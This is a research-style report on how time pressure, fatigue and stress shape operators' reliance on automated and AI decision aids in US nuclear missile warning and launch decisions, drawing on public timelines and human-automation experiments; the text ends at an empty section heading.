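# How fatigue, stress and time pressure change operators' reliance on AI recommendations in nuclear decisions

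## From missile warning to launch order, and where AI comes in

Nuclear-armed states run sensors, command centres and communication links around the clock so that their leaders can learn of a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight and order a response. A nuclear decision chain consists of the people and systems involved at each step, from the first sensor reading, through assessment and advice, to a launch order and its execution. Computers have worked in such chains for decades, and the United States is now preparing to add newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI). An officer in the chain may have a few minutes to judge whether a machine's warning or recommendation is right, possibly at the end of a night shift or in the middle of a crisis. Researchers have studied how fatigue, stress and time pressure alter that kind of judgement, but almost never inside a nuclear command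 system. Applying their findings there requires knowing who makes each judgement, what information they use and how much time they have.

The American chain relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warning, advice and orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that NC3 must never permit a nuclear strike the president has not authorised (negative control) and must always permit one the president has authorised (positive control). These two requirements are in tension when the systems are designed.

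### One warning, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed public timetable for one scenario, a Russian missile attack. The timetable is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. Two commands appear throughout. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, assesses attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is responsible for US nuclear forces.

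| Minutes after launch | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning crews | An infrared satellite registers the missile's exhaust plume, and the data reach the warning centres |
| 4 | NORAD and STRATCOM crews | They report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat to North America |
| 4–9 | Command centres | If confidence is medium or high, they notify the president and dial in advisers |
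| 9–10 | STRATCOM commander | Briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Warning crews | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted impact areas |
| 10–17 | President | Deliberates and may consult |
| 17–20 | President, then the Pentagon war room | The president chooses and proves their identity; the war room formats and sends the order |
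| 20–22 | Missile, submarine and bomber crews | They authenticate the order; silo crews then target and unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | | US silo-based missiles leave |
| 27–30 | | Russian warheads begin to land |

The first people to judge a missile warning use data from infrared satellites, which can detect a rocket only while its engines burn, for four to seven minutes. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, describes their work based on a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since. The instruction divides the job into detection (telling a launch from background such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its allies)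 and notification of the command centres. According to the instruction, crews can adjust the trade-off between catching events and reporting spurious ones, but can never eliminate spurious reports.

Most launches these crews see pose no threat to North America. According to Hayes, the satellite crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see between six and 20 missiles on an uneventful shift. In recent wars the number may reach hundreds in a day. The crews are therefore used to real launches that call for no alarm, and a launch that did threaten North America would appear in the same format on the same screens. They have about three minutes from first detection to give their commanders an answer. The NORAD commander is formally responsible for validating the warning.

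The system's designers did not want anyone to act on one kind of sensor. According to the Congressional Research Service, attack assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Radar is the closest thing in the chain to an independent check, meaning an assessment of the underlying data that does not depend on another person's or machine's conclusion. But in Blair's timetable, the radars do not begin to confirm the attack until minute 10, after the STRATCOM commander has briefed the president and recommended a response.

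Accounts of the conference differ in tone. The Congressional Research Service describes the president joining an emergency call with the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who present an assessment and explain the options. In Blair's account, some senior advisers fail to get on the line in time, in both real events and exercises, and those who join listen passively unless the president asks for their views. The STRATCOM commander has about one minute to describe the threat, the options and their consequences, mainly civilian deaths in Russia.

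The president then decides alone. The Department of Defense states in its handbook on nuclear matters that any use of nuclear weapons requires the president's explicit authorisation, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president relies on a spoken summary, a recommendation and, reportedly, a book of prepared war plans that an aide carries in a satchel. If time permits, the president may ask STRATCOM for an alternative plan. Blair estimates that the president has about seven minutes for all this. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate less than ten.

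The Pentagon war room then asks the president for identity codes and sends an order half the length of a tweet straight to the crews who will carry it out. They have about two minutes to authenticate it. They can use their codes to check that the order is in the proper form, but not that the warning behind it was sound. Proper form isn't a reliable check either, since Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

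The chance to test a warning against data therefore shrinks at every step. Satellite crews can look at the sensor picture, commanders at NORAD and STRATCOM can compare sources once the second source is available, the president can question a briefer, and missile crews can check a code. An automated tool near the sensors could shape every later judgement, including those of people who have never heard of it.

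### Where the deadline comes from

The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time to the United States at about 30 minutes for long-range missiles from Russian territory, and perhaps half that for missiles from submarines close to American shores. On Blair's timetable, a warhead that lands at minute 15 would arrive while the president is still deliberating, three minutes before the war room starts to format an order. To launch before such an impact, everyone in the chain would have to act in much less time than the timetable allows. Some weapons might give no warning, since Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles from submarines to escape detection for their entire flight.

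Flight time determines when the warheads land, but the deadline for deciding comes from plans to launch under attack. This means firing after warning of an attack but before most of the incoming warheads have detonated, so that the attack cannot first destroy the missiles in their silos or the command system that would order their use. In Blair's scenario, the last silo missiles leave at minute 27, just as the first Russian warheads may begin to arrive. Submarines begin launching later, at minutes 35 to 40, after the first impacts, and bombers based in the United States fire or drop their weapons eight to twelve hours after the attack began.

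The Congressional Research Service summarises a long-running dispute over whether the option to launch promptly is worth having. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch so quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, that having both choices strengthens deterrence, and that a president and advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That last claim is a prediction about how people judge uncertain warnings under a deadline, so psychological research can help test it. The claim would also be weaker if a decision aid made ambiguous data look clear.

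US plans also include other options. Some analysts hold that launch under attack was the leading option during the Cold War, while later reviews have reportedly added more limited responses. The president might have far more than half an hour to decide in a war that grew out of a regional conflict, or when considering whether to use nuclear weapons first. The minutes in the table apply to the hardest case, which is a real one, but not to every nuclear decision.

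Much less is public about the other nuclear powers. Russia's leaders face similar missile flight times, and they inherited a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, from the Soviet Union. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director on the US National Security Council, mentions it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Analysts usually say that Soviet engineers built it to get a retaliatory order out even if an attack had killed the leadership or cut it off. Perimeter and launch under attack both respond to the fear of losing the ability to retaliate, but Perimeter puts automation after the leader's decision, or in place of it, rather than before it. The programme's hosts advertise an argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Outsiders cannot confirm how Perimeter works today or how much of it is automatic.

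India and Pakistan share a border, so a missile between them could arrive in a fraction of the half-hour that Washington and Moscow have. There may be no time for a ten-minute conference or for a second type of sensor to report. The American instruction that Hayes analyses suggests how short flight times affect warning standards. For strategic warning, STRATCOM demands reports that are timely, accurate and unambiguous. For shorter-range missiles in a regional war, commanders adopted "assured" warning, which gives priority to the fastest possible report even if more reports are false. In peacetime, an operator in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, as a guard against slips. In a crisis, the site commander may cut that to one, removing the safeguard when operators are most likely to be hasty. The regional and strategic systems also share satellites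 and ground stations, and Hayes worries that errors could pass between them.

### Automation in the chain as of late 2026

A *decision aid* is any automated system, with or without AI, that gives an operator an alert, an assessment or a recommended action. A fixed rule that flags a hot spot on an infrared image is a decision aid, and a language model that drafted response options would be one too. By that definition, the chain has long contained many decision aids.

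Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes early-warning software that uses explicit rules to identify a ballistic missile's launch and trajectory, then passes the result to human operators to validate. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) similarly describes existing systems as semi-automated, with people still interpreting the data. Planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose workings they can inspect and predict.

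Pathfinder is the clearest case of a newer tool already in use. NORAD uses it to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture. Previously, the data stayed in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner report that operators now assess threats faster, but give no figure on whether they assess them more accurately. Their primer also lists image recognition, language processing and predictive analytics as historical uses in NC3. However, it doesn't clearly separate what such tools do from what they could do, so it is weak evidence that any particular one is in service.

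Development work is easier to document, and much of it concerns the sensor end of the chain. Agahi writes that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. It could let through a false track, which the crew would then see as confirmed by the software, or discard the track of a real missile, which the crew might then never see.

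The most recent plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported in September that the unit was asking companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, partly because existing tools have difficulty distinguishing closely spaced objects. It would show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It would issue alerts with confidence scores, which could go to an analyst who acts on each one, to a person who supervises and can step in, or directly into an automated workflow.

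This is a call for proposals, which closed on 24 September 2026, not a working system. Peck writes about missile defence and does not mention nuclear command; Agahi connects the plan with nuclear early warning. If a tool like this reached the strategic warning crews, its speed and its confidence score would both matter a good deal. Five seconds is less than 3 per cent of the three minutes those crews have, so nearly all of that time would remain for human assessment, provided that commanders did not shorten it because the tool was fast. At minute 4 the crews have to state their own confidence, and the tool's score would give them a draft of that judgement. Peck lists performance targets for the software's speed and accuracy, but none for the accuracy of the analyst and the software together.

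For later steps in the chain, the public record consists of statements of intent. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop". Mishra and Reiner, who quote him, see a marked change from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI. Cotton also spoke of bridging a gap "toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that much of the adoption still lay ahead. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed NC3 modernisation and AI integration among current efforts, but there is no public detail on which systems he meant. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome, a missile-defence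 programme whose command-and-control system is still being developed. Although Golden Dome is a defensive system, its operators would be watching many of the same missiles as missile-warning crews.

Other accounts of AI's role are forecasts or conjecture. Mishra and Reiner expect military decision-support systems within four or five years that generate and compare several courses of action in seconds. They are writing about military command in general, and they name no fielded system that recommends a nuclear response to a president. Agahi proposes two plausible uses for AI, comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and detecting when a warning comes from a faulty sensor. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' remarks that the military is bringing AI into efforts to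 predict and disrupt an enemy launch before it happens. This is a journalist's inference about largely secret programmes. If it were correct, operators would be judging predictions instead of detections, and radar could not confirm them because no missile would have launched yet.

AI may also shorten the time available even if the United States doesn't use it in its own chain. In an August 2026 speech covered in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Correll warned that adversaries' use of AI in cyberattacks and targeting could compress decision timelines and raise the risk of escalation.

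### Following a machine, and failing to

Researchers who study people and automation use *reliance* neutrally, to mean the extent to which an operator's decision follows a decision aid, whether or not the aid is right. A warning crew that acts on an alert is relying on it even if the alert is wrong. An increase in reliance therefore does not show whether decisions got better.

*Overreliance*, called misuse in some studies, means accepting the aid's output when it is wrong. For example, a crew might report high confidence in an attack because software misclassified something else as a group of missiles. Accepting a wrong all-clear is also overreliance.

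*Underreliance*, which some studies call disuse, is rejecting the aid's output when it is right. A crew makes this error if it dismisses a real track after a long run of false ones. Under a plan to launch before impact, overreliance could start a nuclear war by mistake, while underreliance could use up the time left to launch the silo missiles. A training programme that only taught operators to distrust machines would replace overreliance with underreliance.

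*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Suppose an officer sees an alert marked 95 per cent and reports high confidence without checking a second satellite for the same plume. The officer has shown automation bias even if the alert was correct, but in that case no harm follows and nobody notices the skipped check. A record of good outcomes is therefore weak evidence that operators are free of the bias.

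*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. It can set in during a quiet shift with no alerts. A crew that seldom checks what a track filter discards may be acting sensibly if the filter discards one real missile in ten million, but complacently if it discards one in a thousand. Crews can measure a filter's error rate against test launches, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars, but no one has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so they have to partly guess the error rate that should determine how often they check.

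## How operators combine their own judgement with a machine's recommendation

An officer who receives an automated alert has to give one answer, even if the alert disagrees with their own reading of the data. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly through work on radar, is the standard way to describe such yes-or-no judgements. If an attack is under way, the officer either reports it (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). If there is no attack, the officer either reports one (a false alarm) or doesn't (a correct rejection).

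How often an operator misses an attack or raises a false alarm depends partly on sensitivity, which is how well the operator can tell attacks from harmless events. It also depends on the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the operator requires before reporting an attack. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better data or a better reading of the data.

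The theory includes a rule for setting the threshold. An operator who wants to keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible should report an attack when:

P(evidence | attack) ÷ P(evidence | no attack) > [P(no attack) ÷ P(attack)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The left side is how many times more likely the evidence would be during an attack than without one. The right side is the threshold, which is high when attacks are rare or when false alarms do much more harm than misses. Either error could be catastrophic in nuclear warning, and there is no agreed ratio for weighing their harms, so a crew can't use the rule to set an exact threshold, but can use it to work out whether the threshold should rise or fall as conditions change.

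An alert from a good decision aid means an attack is more likely, so operators should need less evidence of their own after an alert and more without one. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that operators adjust the amount of evidence they require in this way, but by too little to make the best use of the aid.

### An illustrative calculation

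Suppose, for illustration, that one suspicious event in 100,000 is an attack, and that an aid flags 99 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of harmless events. Ten million events would include 100 attacks. The aid would flag 99 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless events, so only about 1 per cent of flagged events would be attacks. The aid would still classify about 99.9 per cent of all events correctly. An officer who mistook the 99 per cent detection rate for the probability that a flagged event was an attack would overestimate that probability about a hundredfold.

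Suppose an operator independently checks every flagged event, and the check confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms. It would confirm about 94 attacks and 500 false alarms. About 16 per cent of confirmed warnings would therefore be real attacks, which is still far from certain but 16 times the share for the alert alone.

The operator may not check everything. Let *c* be the share of warnings that the operator accepts without a check, and *f* the share of false alarms that survive a check. The share of false alarms that the operator passes on is then:

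c + (1 − c)f

If *f* is 5 per cent, an operator who checks every warning confirms 5 per cent of the false alarms. An operator who accepts half of the warnings unchecked and checks the rest confirms 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.05), or 52.5 per cent. The second operator would confirm two or three more real attacks than the first, but also 4,750 more false alarms.

| What the operator does | Real attacks confirmed, out of 100 | False alarms confirmed, out of about 10,000 | Chance that a confirmed warning is an attack |
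|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Checks every alert | 94 | 500 | 16% |
| Accepts one alert in 20 unchecked | 94 | 975 | 9% |
| Accepts half of alerts unchecked | 97 | 5,250 | 2% |
| Checks every alert, but shares the aid's faulty data in half of the false alarms | 94 | 5,250 | 2% |

An operator who skips even one check in 20 nearly doubles the number of false alarms that get through, because a good check lets very few through.

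Pressure can act on *c*, on *f* or on both. An operator with a deadline might check fewer warnings, which raises *c*. A tired operator might check every warning but read the data badly, which raises *f*. If *c* stayed at zero and *f* rose from 5 to 10 per cent, about 9 per cent of confirmed warnings would be attacks, much the same as for the operator who skips one check in 20. Reducing skipped checks would require giving operators the time or motivation to make them, while improving poor checks would require clearer data, more practice or more sleep. Once *c* is high, improving the checks does little good. At *c* = 0.5, an operator whose checks never missed a false alarm would still pass on half of all false alarms, because half the warnings would go unchecked.

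Pressure may also move the operator's threshold. Suppose the evidence from attacks and the evidence from false alarms follow bell curves of equal width. If the operator in the example demanded more evidence, so that only 1 per cent of false alarms passed the check, a confirmed warning would be an attack about 45 per cent of the time. But the operator would also reject about 17 per cent of the flagged attacks instead of 5 per cent.

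The 16 per cent figure holds only if the operator's check and the aid fail for different reasons. In the last row of the table, half of the false alarms come from a fault in data that both use, such as a patch of sunlight that looks like a missile plume to both the software and a person. An operator who checks every alert with care still confirms all of those false alarms. The outcome is as bad as if the operator had skipped half the checks, and more care would not improve it. Checking against a different kind of sensor would help, but in Blair's timetable the radars do not begin to confirm an attack until minute 10. Software that merges satellite and radar data into one picture could also weaken the check if the operator cannot consult each sensor separately.

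These results all depend on how common attacks are. If one suspicious event in 1,000 were an attack, as someone might believe in a severe crisis, an alert would be right about half the time, and an alert confirmed by the operator's check would be right 95 per cent of the time. An operator who expects war should therefore need less evidence from the sensors. But if that expectation is mistaken, the same reasoning would make the operator far too confident in a false alarm.

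### Where attention goes

Complacency and automation bias can both raise *c*. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor an automated system, and automation bias in people who receive advice from a decision aid. In both cases, Parasuraman and Manzey argued, the operator gives too little attention to the information that would expose the machine's error. The operator may then fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission) or act on a wrong alert (an error of commission).

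Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people did several tasks at once. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises this work. Participants who did some tasks by hand while monitoring an automated one were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. When monitoring was their only task, reliability made no difference to complacency. People doing several tasks seem to shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. In another experiment, participants caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

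Eye-tracking studies support this account, since people who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. But looking at the right place is not enough, because two research teams put the automated task in the centre of the screen and still did not eliminate complacency. In the calculation above, an operator who never looks raises *c*, and one who looks without taking in the data raises *f*.

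Merritt and colleagues note that moving attention away from a reliable machine may be rational. An operator with four tasks and an aid that rarely fails may do better overall by watching the aid less. Some researchers infer complacency only when an operator has missed an error, but critics find this circular because it defines the behaviour by its supposed result. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing how often people check with how often they should, but they must then judge consequences as well as error rates. An amount of checking that is sensible for an aid that sorts routine reports could be reckless for one that helps to identify a nuclear attack.

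These experiments suggest that if software took over detecting and assessing launches, a missile-warning crew's attention would drift towards its other task, notifying the command centres. This is an inference, since none of the experiments Merritt and colleagues describe involved a warning crew.

Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 online workers about their attitudes to monitoring automation under a heavy workload, then asked how often they would check various automated systems in imagined situations. The attitude scores correlated moderately with the answers (−0.42), but both measures were self-reported. Until someone measures how people with different scores actually behave, the score would be a poor basis for choosing warning officers.

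### Adviser or trigger

Error counts cannot show whether an operator skipped a check or did it poorly. Response times can help, because an operator who simply copies the aid's answer should respond quickly. Researchers can use evidence accumulation models to infer from accuracy and response times together how someone reached a decision.

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues applied one such model to a simulated air traffic control task. Participants watched two aircraft approach an intersection and had eight seconds to say whether the aircraft would later come too close to each other (a "conflict"). The model represents this choice as a race between two running totals of evidence, one for each answer. Each total starts at a random level and rises at its own constant rate within a trial,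 and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. The response time is the time the winning total takes to reach its threshold, plus a short time for taking in the display and pressing a key. The rates also vary randomly between trials, so the same person can give different answers to very similar displays.

Advice can affect the race in two ways. If the aid recommends "conflict", it may speed up the total for "conflict", which the researchers call excitation, and it may slow down the total for "no conflict", which they call inhibition. Strong enough excitation could carry a total to its threshold without any evidence from the aircraft on the screen, so the aid alone would trigger the response. Inhibition only holds back the opposing answer, so the person still needs some evidence from the display to respond.

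The team tested 24 people, mostly young adults, who each made 2,400 decisions, half with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. When they worked alone, participants were about as accurate as the aid. The researchers told them that the aid was imperfect and that the penalty for accepting wrong advice would be much larger than the penalty for rejecting good advice. In the scoring, it was nine times as large.

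| | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid | Time for a correct answer without the aid | Time for a correct answer with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on which the aid was right | 89% | 94% | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Trials on which the aid was wrong | 89% | 73% | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

Across both kinds of trial, people using the aid were right about 92 per cent of the time, slightly more often than people or the aid alone. But wrong advice raised their error rate from 11 to 27 per cent, despite the warning and the penalty. People who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79.

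The response times suggest that participants checked the advice, although accepting about 18 per cent of it unchecked (*c* = 0.18) would have produced the same increase in errors. Good advice did not make people faster, and people who overcame bad advice took almost half a second longer than they did on matching trials without the aid. When the researchers fitted the model, they found strong inhibition and only weak excitation. Participants were still looking at the aircraft, but the advice made it harder for them to reach the opposite conclusion, so their check was not independent. A warning officer who sees the software's recommendation before the raw data could have the same difficulty.

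A more reliable aid can have a stronger effect on an operator's response. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of air traffic task and model to compare aids of different reliability. When the aid was right 75 per cent of the time, participants mainly treated it as an adviser. When it was right 95 per cent of the time, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, so the advice did more to trigger their response. Participants also trusted the 95 per cent aid more, and those who trusted an aid more tended to draw more directly on its advice. This correlation does not prove that trust caused them to do so.

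The earlier experiment, with its 90 per cent aid, had produced mostly inhibition. The paper reporting it predicted that people might switch to excitation if they knew that an aid was more accurate than they were, or if the penalty for accepting bad advice was small. The later result is consistent with the first prediction. The switch probably also depends on the person's own skill and on the penalties, so the two experiments do not establish a fixed boundary between 90 and 95 per cent.

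It is also unclear which measure of reliability would influence a warning crew. Aircraft conflicts were common in the experiments, so an aid with a good overall record was also right most of the times it signalled a conflict. When attacks are extremely rare, the two measures can differ widely. The aid in the illustrative calculation is correct on about 99.9 per cent of events but on only 1 per cent of its alerts, and when it gives no alert it is wrong about once in ten million events. Operators with experience of such an aid might come to doubt its alerts and accept the absence of an alert without question. They would then almost never challenge a filter that wrongly discarded the track of a real missile.

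### After many false alarms

Operators rarely know an aid's true error rate, so they have to learn it from experience. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) examined this learning using data from three earlier experiments with 240 students. Each student classified vessels on a maritime surveillance display, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. After every vessel, they estimated the probability that the automation would be right next time. In most of the experimental conditions, the automation's true reliability changed partway through without warning.

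The students' estimates moved towards the true figure, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome had a large effect. The researchers compared several models of how people learn. In one of them, the delta rule, a person moves their estimate after each outcome some fraction of the way towards what just happened. In symbols, the new estimate is:

r + α(outcome − r)

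Here *r* is the old estimate, the outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. In the best model overall, each person used this rule to keep two estimates, one that changed slowly and one that changed quickly. The person normally used the slow estimate, but switched to the fast one when the two were far enough apart to suggest that something had changed.

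This can abruptly lower a person's opinion of an aid. In one group of students, the two learning rates averaged 0.03 and 0.35, and the gap that caused a switch averaged 0.31. Someone with those values who first judged an aid to be 90 per cent reliable would lower the estimate to 87 per cent after one error. After a second error in a row, the gap would be wide enough for the person to switch to the fast estimate, and the judged reliability would drop to 38 per cent. After five errors in a row, it would be about 10 per cent.

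Not all the students learned this way. Of those whose data clearly favoured one model, 7 to 47 per cent, depending on the condition, were best described by a model in which they never updated their estimate. Two officers on the same crew could therefore see the same run of errors and form very different opinions of the aid.

The errors in these experiments were wrong vessel classifications, not false warnings of attack, and the students received the right answer within moments. The results still suggest how repeated false alarms could reduce an operator's trust, often called the "cry wolf" effect. People are more likely to accept advice from automation they judge reliable, so an operator whose estimate of a system's reliability has fallen sharply may stop acting on its alerts or even looking into them.

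The lower estimate may be accurate, because with about 100 false alarms for every attack, any given alert is almost certainly false. But an operator who dismisses every alert for that reason will miss every attack, despite being right 99 per cent of the time. It is sensible to check an alert that has a 1 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, even though the effort will nearly always prove unnecessary.

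Suppose the operator in the illustrative calculation dismisses half of the alerts without looking and checks the other half properly. The operator would confirm about 47 attacks and 250 false alarms. A confirmed warning would still have a 16 per cent chance of being an attack, the same as for the operator who checks everything, but 53 of the 100 attacks would go unreported instead of six. A supervisor who reviewed only the confirmed warnings would not notice the problem. To find it, the supervisor would have to examine the dismissed alerts, or insert realistic test attacks among the alerts and count how many the operator reported.

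## What time pressure does to reliance

Someone with less time to look at a screen gathers less evidence from it. A decision aid's recommendation takes only a moment to read, so under a short deadline it makes up a larger share of the evidence the person has. Time pressure could therefore increase reliance even if the person is careful and trusts the aid no more than before.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues list the ways people cope with deadlines, according to earlier research. People work faster, concentrate on the information that seems most important, or ignore some information. They may also stick to one familiar way of solving a problem, even a poor one. In the earlier calculation, hasty reading raises *f* (the share of false alarms that survive a check), and ignoring the data raises *c* (the share of warnings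 accepted without a check).

Relying more on an aid under a deadline can be the right thing to do. Suppose a person and an aid each estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. The most accurate way to combine the two estimates is to give the aid's estimate a weight of:

v(person) ÷ [v(person) + v(aid)]

The best weight to give the aid depends on the variance, or average squared error, of the person's estimate and the aid's. If the two are equally precise, the best weight is one half. If halving the available time then doubled the variance of the person's estimate, the best weight on the aid would rise to two thirds. But people can apply this rule only if they know roughly how accurate the aid is. The extra weight applies to good and bad advice alike, so it can improve the average answer while making each piece of wrong advice more harmful.

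### When deadlines made people follow the aid

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets with an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. Their greater dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

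*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a related experiment by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Complying under time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. The weighting rule would predict this, because a quick look at an easy target is nearly as good as a long one, so the advice adds little.

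People who get used to following an aid under time pressure can keep doing so when they have more time. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, gave 72 students two sessions with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Students whose first session was rushed kept following the aid's advice in the second, even when they had time to overrule it. This did not lower their scores, because the aid was nearly always right. A warning crew that mostly practised fast drills with a faultless aid might form the same habit and keep it during a real event, even if it had time to check the aid's advice.

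### When they didn't

Other experiments have not found this increase. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in 240 X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a weapon. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second and then went grey. Participants then uncovered it by moving a small window with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of the image they inspected. One group had five seconds per image and the other had ten. For half of the images, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time first signalled whether there was a weapon.

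The group with five seconds was less accurate (84 per cent against 90 per cent). They moved the window faster and, when there was no weapon, stopped searching after uncovering less of the image. Their accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on images with a weapon and four points lower on images without one. They also needed more evidence before reporting a weapon.

The rules of the task may explain part of that shift, because the researchers counted a late answer as "no weapon". The type of error that increases under a deadline therefore depends partly on what happens if nobody answers in time. In the American nuclear chain, nobody may launch without the president's order, so if time runs out the missiles stay in their silos. Plans to launch under attack make that outcome look dangerous, which could push people towards the opposite error, acting on a false alarm.

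Time pressure also made people depend more on their expectations. In the luggage experiment, 70 per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, participants were just as accurate when a weapon was somewhere else, but with five seconds they were almost five points less accurate for weapons in unexpected places. A hurried warning crew might likewise miss signs of a fault or an attack that did not fit the scenario they expected.

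The deadline did not make participants depend more on the aid by any measure. They were slightly more accurate without the aid (88 per cent) than with it (86 per cent). Rieger and colleagues suggest that much tighter deadlines in the earlier experiments may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their own task was also fairly easy and their aid only moderately reliable, so it made sense for participants not to rely on it.

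Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports different results from two later experiments with a better aid. Participants looked for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people who worked alone worse at telling whether a target was there, but not people with a highly reliable aid. Participants inspected less of the image when they were short of time, and also when they had the aid. The researchers concluded that people followed the aid without checking its recommendations thoroughly.

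So the aid protected performance partly by replacing the operator's check. This weakness would show up only when the aid failed, which could take a long time if the aid was highly reliable.

### Advice before or after the operator's own look

An operator can look at the data before or after seeing the aid's advice. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) compared the two orders in two luggage-screening experiments. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Some worked alone, while others had either a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one.

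In the first experiment, participants with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the image. The shorter deadline made performance worse with or without an aid. In the second experiment, participants with an aid inspected the image, then saw the advice, then made a final decision. The shorter deadline harmed only the participants without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

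One explanation is that people who see the advice first use it to decide how to search, so a short look adds little to what the aid gave them, whereas people who look first have their own impression to compare with the advice. In the air traffic experiments by Strickland and colleagues, advice shown at the start of a decision made it harder for people to reach the opposite answer, which fits this explanation. But Rieger and Manzey compared the two orders across separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the difference in results. In their later search study, a highly reliable aid could remove the harm from a deadline while people searched less, so better performance under pressure does not prove that people checked independently.

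Later papers cite the 2020 study for different findings. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) write that the study's participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both could be true, because people can follow an aid less often overall and still accept many of its errors. Experiments therefore need to report separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, with and without a deadline.

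In missile warning, it is difficult for operators to examine events before the software flags them, because alerts are partly meant to direct their attention. The software could still show the raw data first and withhold its classification and confidence score until the crew had recorded a judgement, but this would use some of the three minutes the crew has to report.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

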